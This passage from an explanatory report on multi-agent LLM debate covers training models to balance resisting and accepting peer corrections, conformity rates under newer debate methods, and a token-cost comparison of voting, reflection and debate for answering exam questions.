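| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Corrections nearly disappeared when models were trained only to resist. This training didn't improve resistance in the 70-billion-parameter model, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. In the two smaller models, resistance roughly doubled or more, but acceptance fell from around 60% to around 20%.

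Balanced training also made a mixed pair of models more reliable. When the untrained 70-billion-parameter model debated an 8-billion-parameter one, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the larger model spoke first, because the smaller one then had the first chance to persuade. Training the larger model removed most of this loss and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

In an analysis of a trained 8-billion-parameter model, the probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. Whether the proposed answer was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. So the training seems to teach a model to switch when it rates the other answer as more plausible. This works as long as the model rates right answers as more plausible than wrong ones, but it doesn't protect against an error that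 the model shares with its peers.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) presents a more recent method, which adjusts the relationships between debating agents as the state of the group changes. With Qwen3-8B on four tests, correct agents in the minority joined a wrong majority 15.8% of the time on average, compared with 39.7% in ordinary debate. Wrong agents in the minority joined a correct majority 87.0% of the time, up from 73.2%. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 12 points over ordinary debate, which often does worse than a plain vote. These results come from the method's own developers.

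Reducing conformity can lower accuracy if it also prevents corrections. In the same tests, a rival method called CortexDebate cut harmful conformity on competition maths problems from 51.4% to 23.3%, but it also cut beneficial conformity from 73.9% to 59.6%. Its accuracy was 69.3%, seven percentage points below ordinary debate.

### Choosing a method for one task

Suppose a developer wants GPT-4o to answer exam questions like the 4,900 that Hao and colleagues used, but cannot check the answers. Hao and colleagues measured the accuracy and cost of each option. Reflection and debate are used only on questions where the five agents disagree, about a fifth of the total.

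| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote of five agents | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reflection on disputed questions, then a vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Debate on disputed questions, then a vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Over 1,000 questions, a vote uses 2.8 million more tokens than a single agent and gets about 11 more answers right, or roughly 255,000 tokens per additional correct answer. Adding reflection uses another 969,000 tokens and gets about 11 more right, at roughly 86,000 tokens each. Together, the two steps use about 170,000 tokens per additional correct answer.

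A plain vote is never the best choice here, because anyone willing to spend 255,000 tokens on a correct answer should also be willing to spend the tokens for reflection. If a correct answer is worth less than 170,000 tokens, one agent is enough. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, that threshold is 85 cents.

Debate uses another 2.55 million tokens per 1,000 questions and gains no accuracy over reflection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points. Even at the top of that range, each additional correct answer would require about 430,000 more tokens.

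The choice could differ for another model or task. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models judge other models' responses. On LLMBar, a benchmark for such judgements, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 77.8% of the time with a vote and 81.8% with debate. On a set of reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% with a vote to 74.0% with debate. Hu and colleagues also save tokens by ending a debate once the judges' results stop changing, but this can't preserve a minority answer if the models holding it switch to the majority's in the first round. They didn't compare debate with reflection, in which a model reconsiders its answer alone, so a developer would need to test whether reflection gives Gemini the same four-point gain on LLMBar before using debate there.
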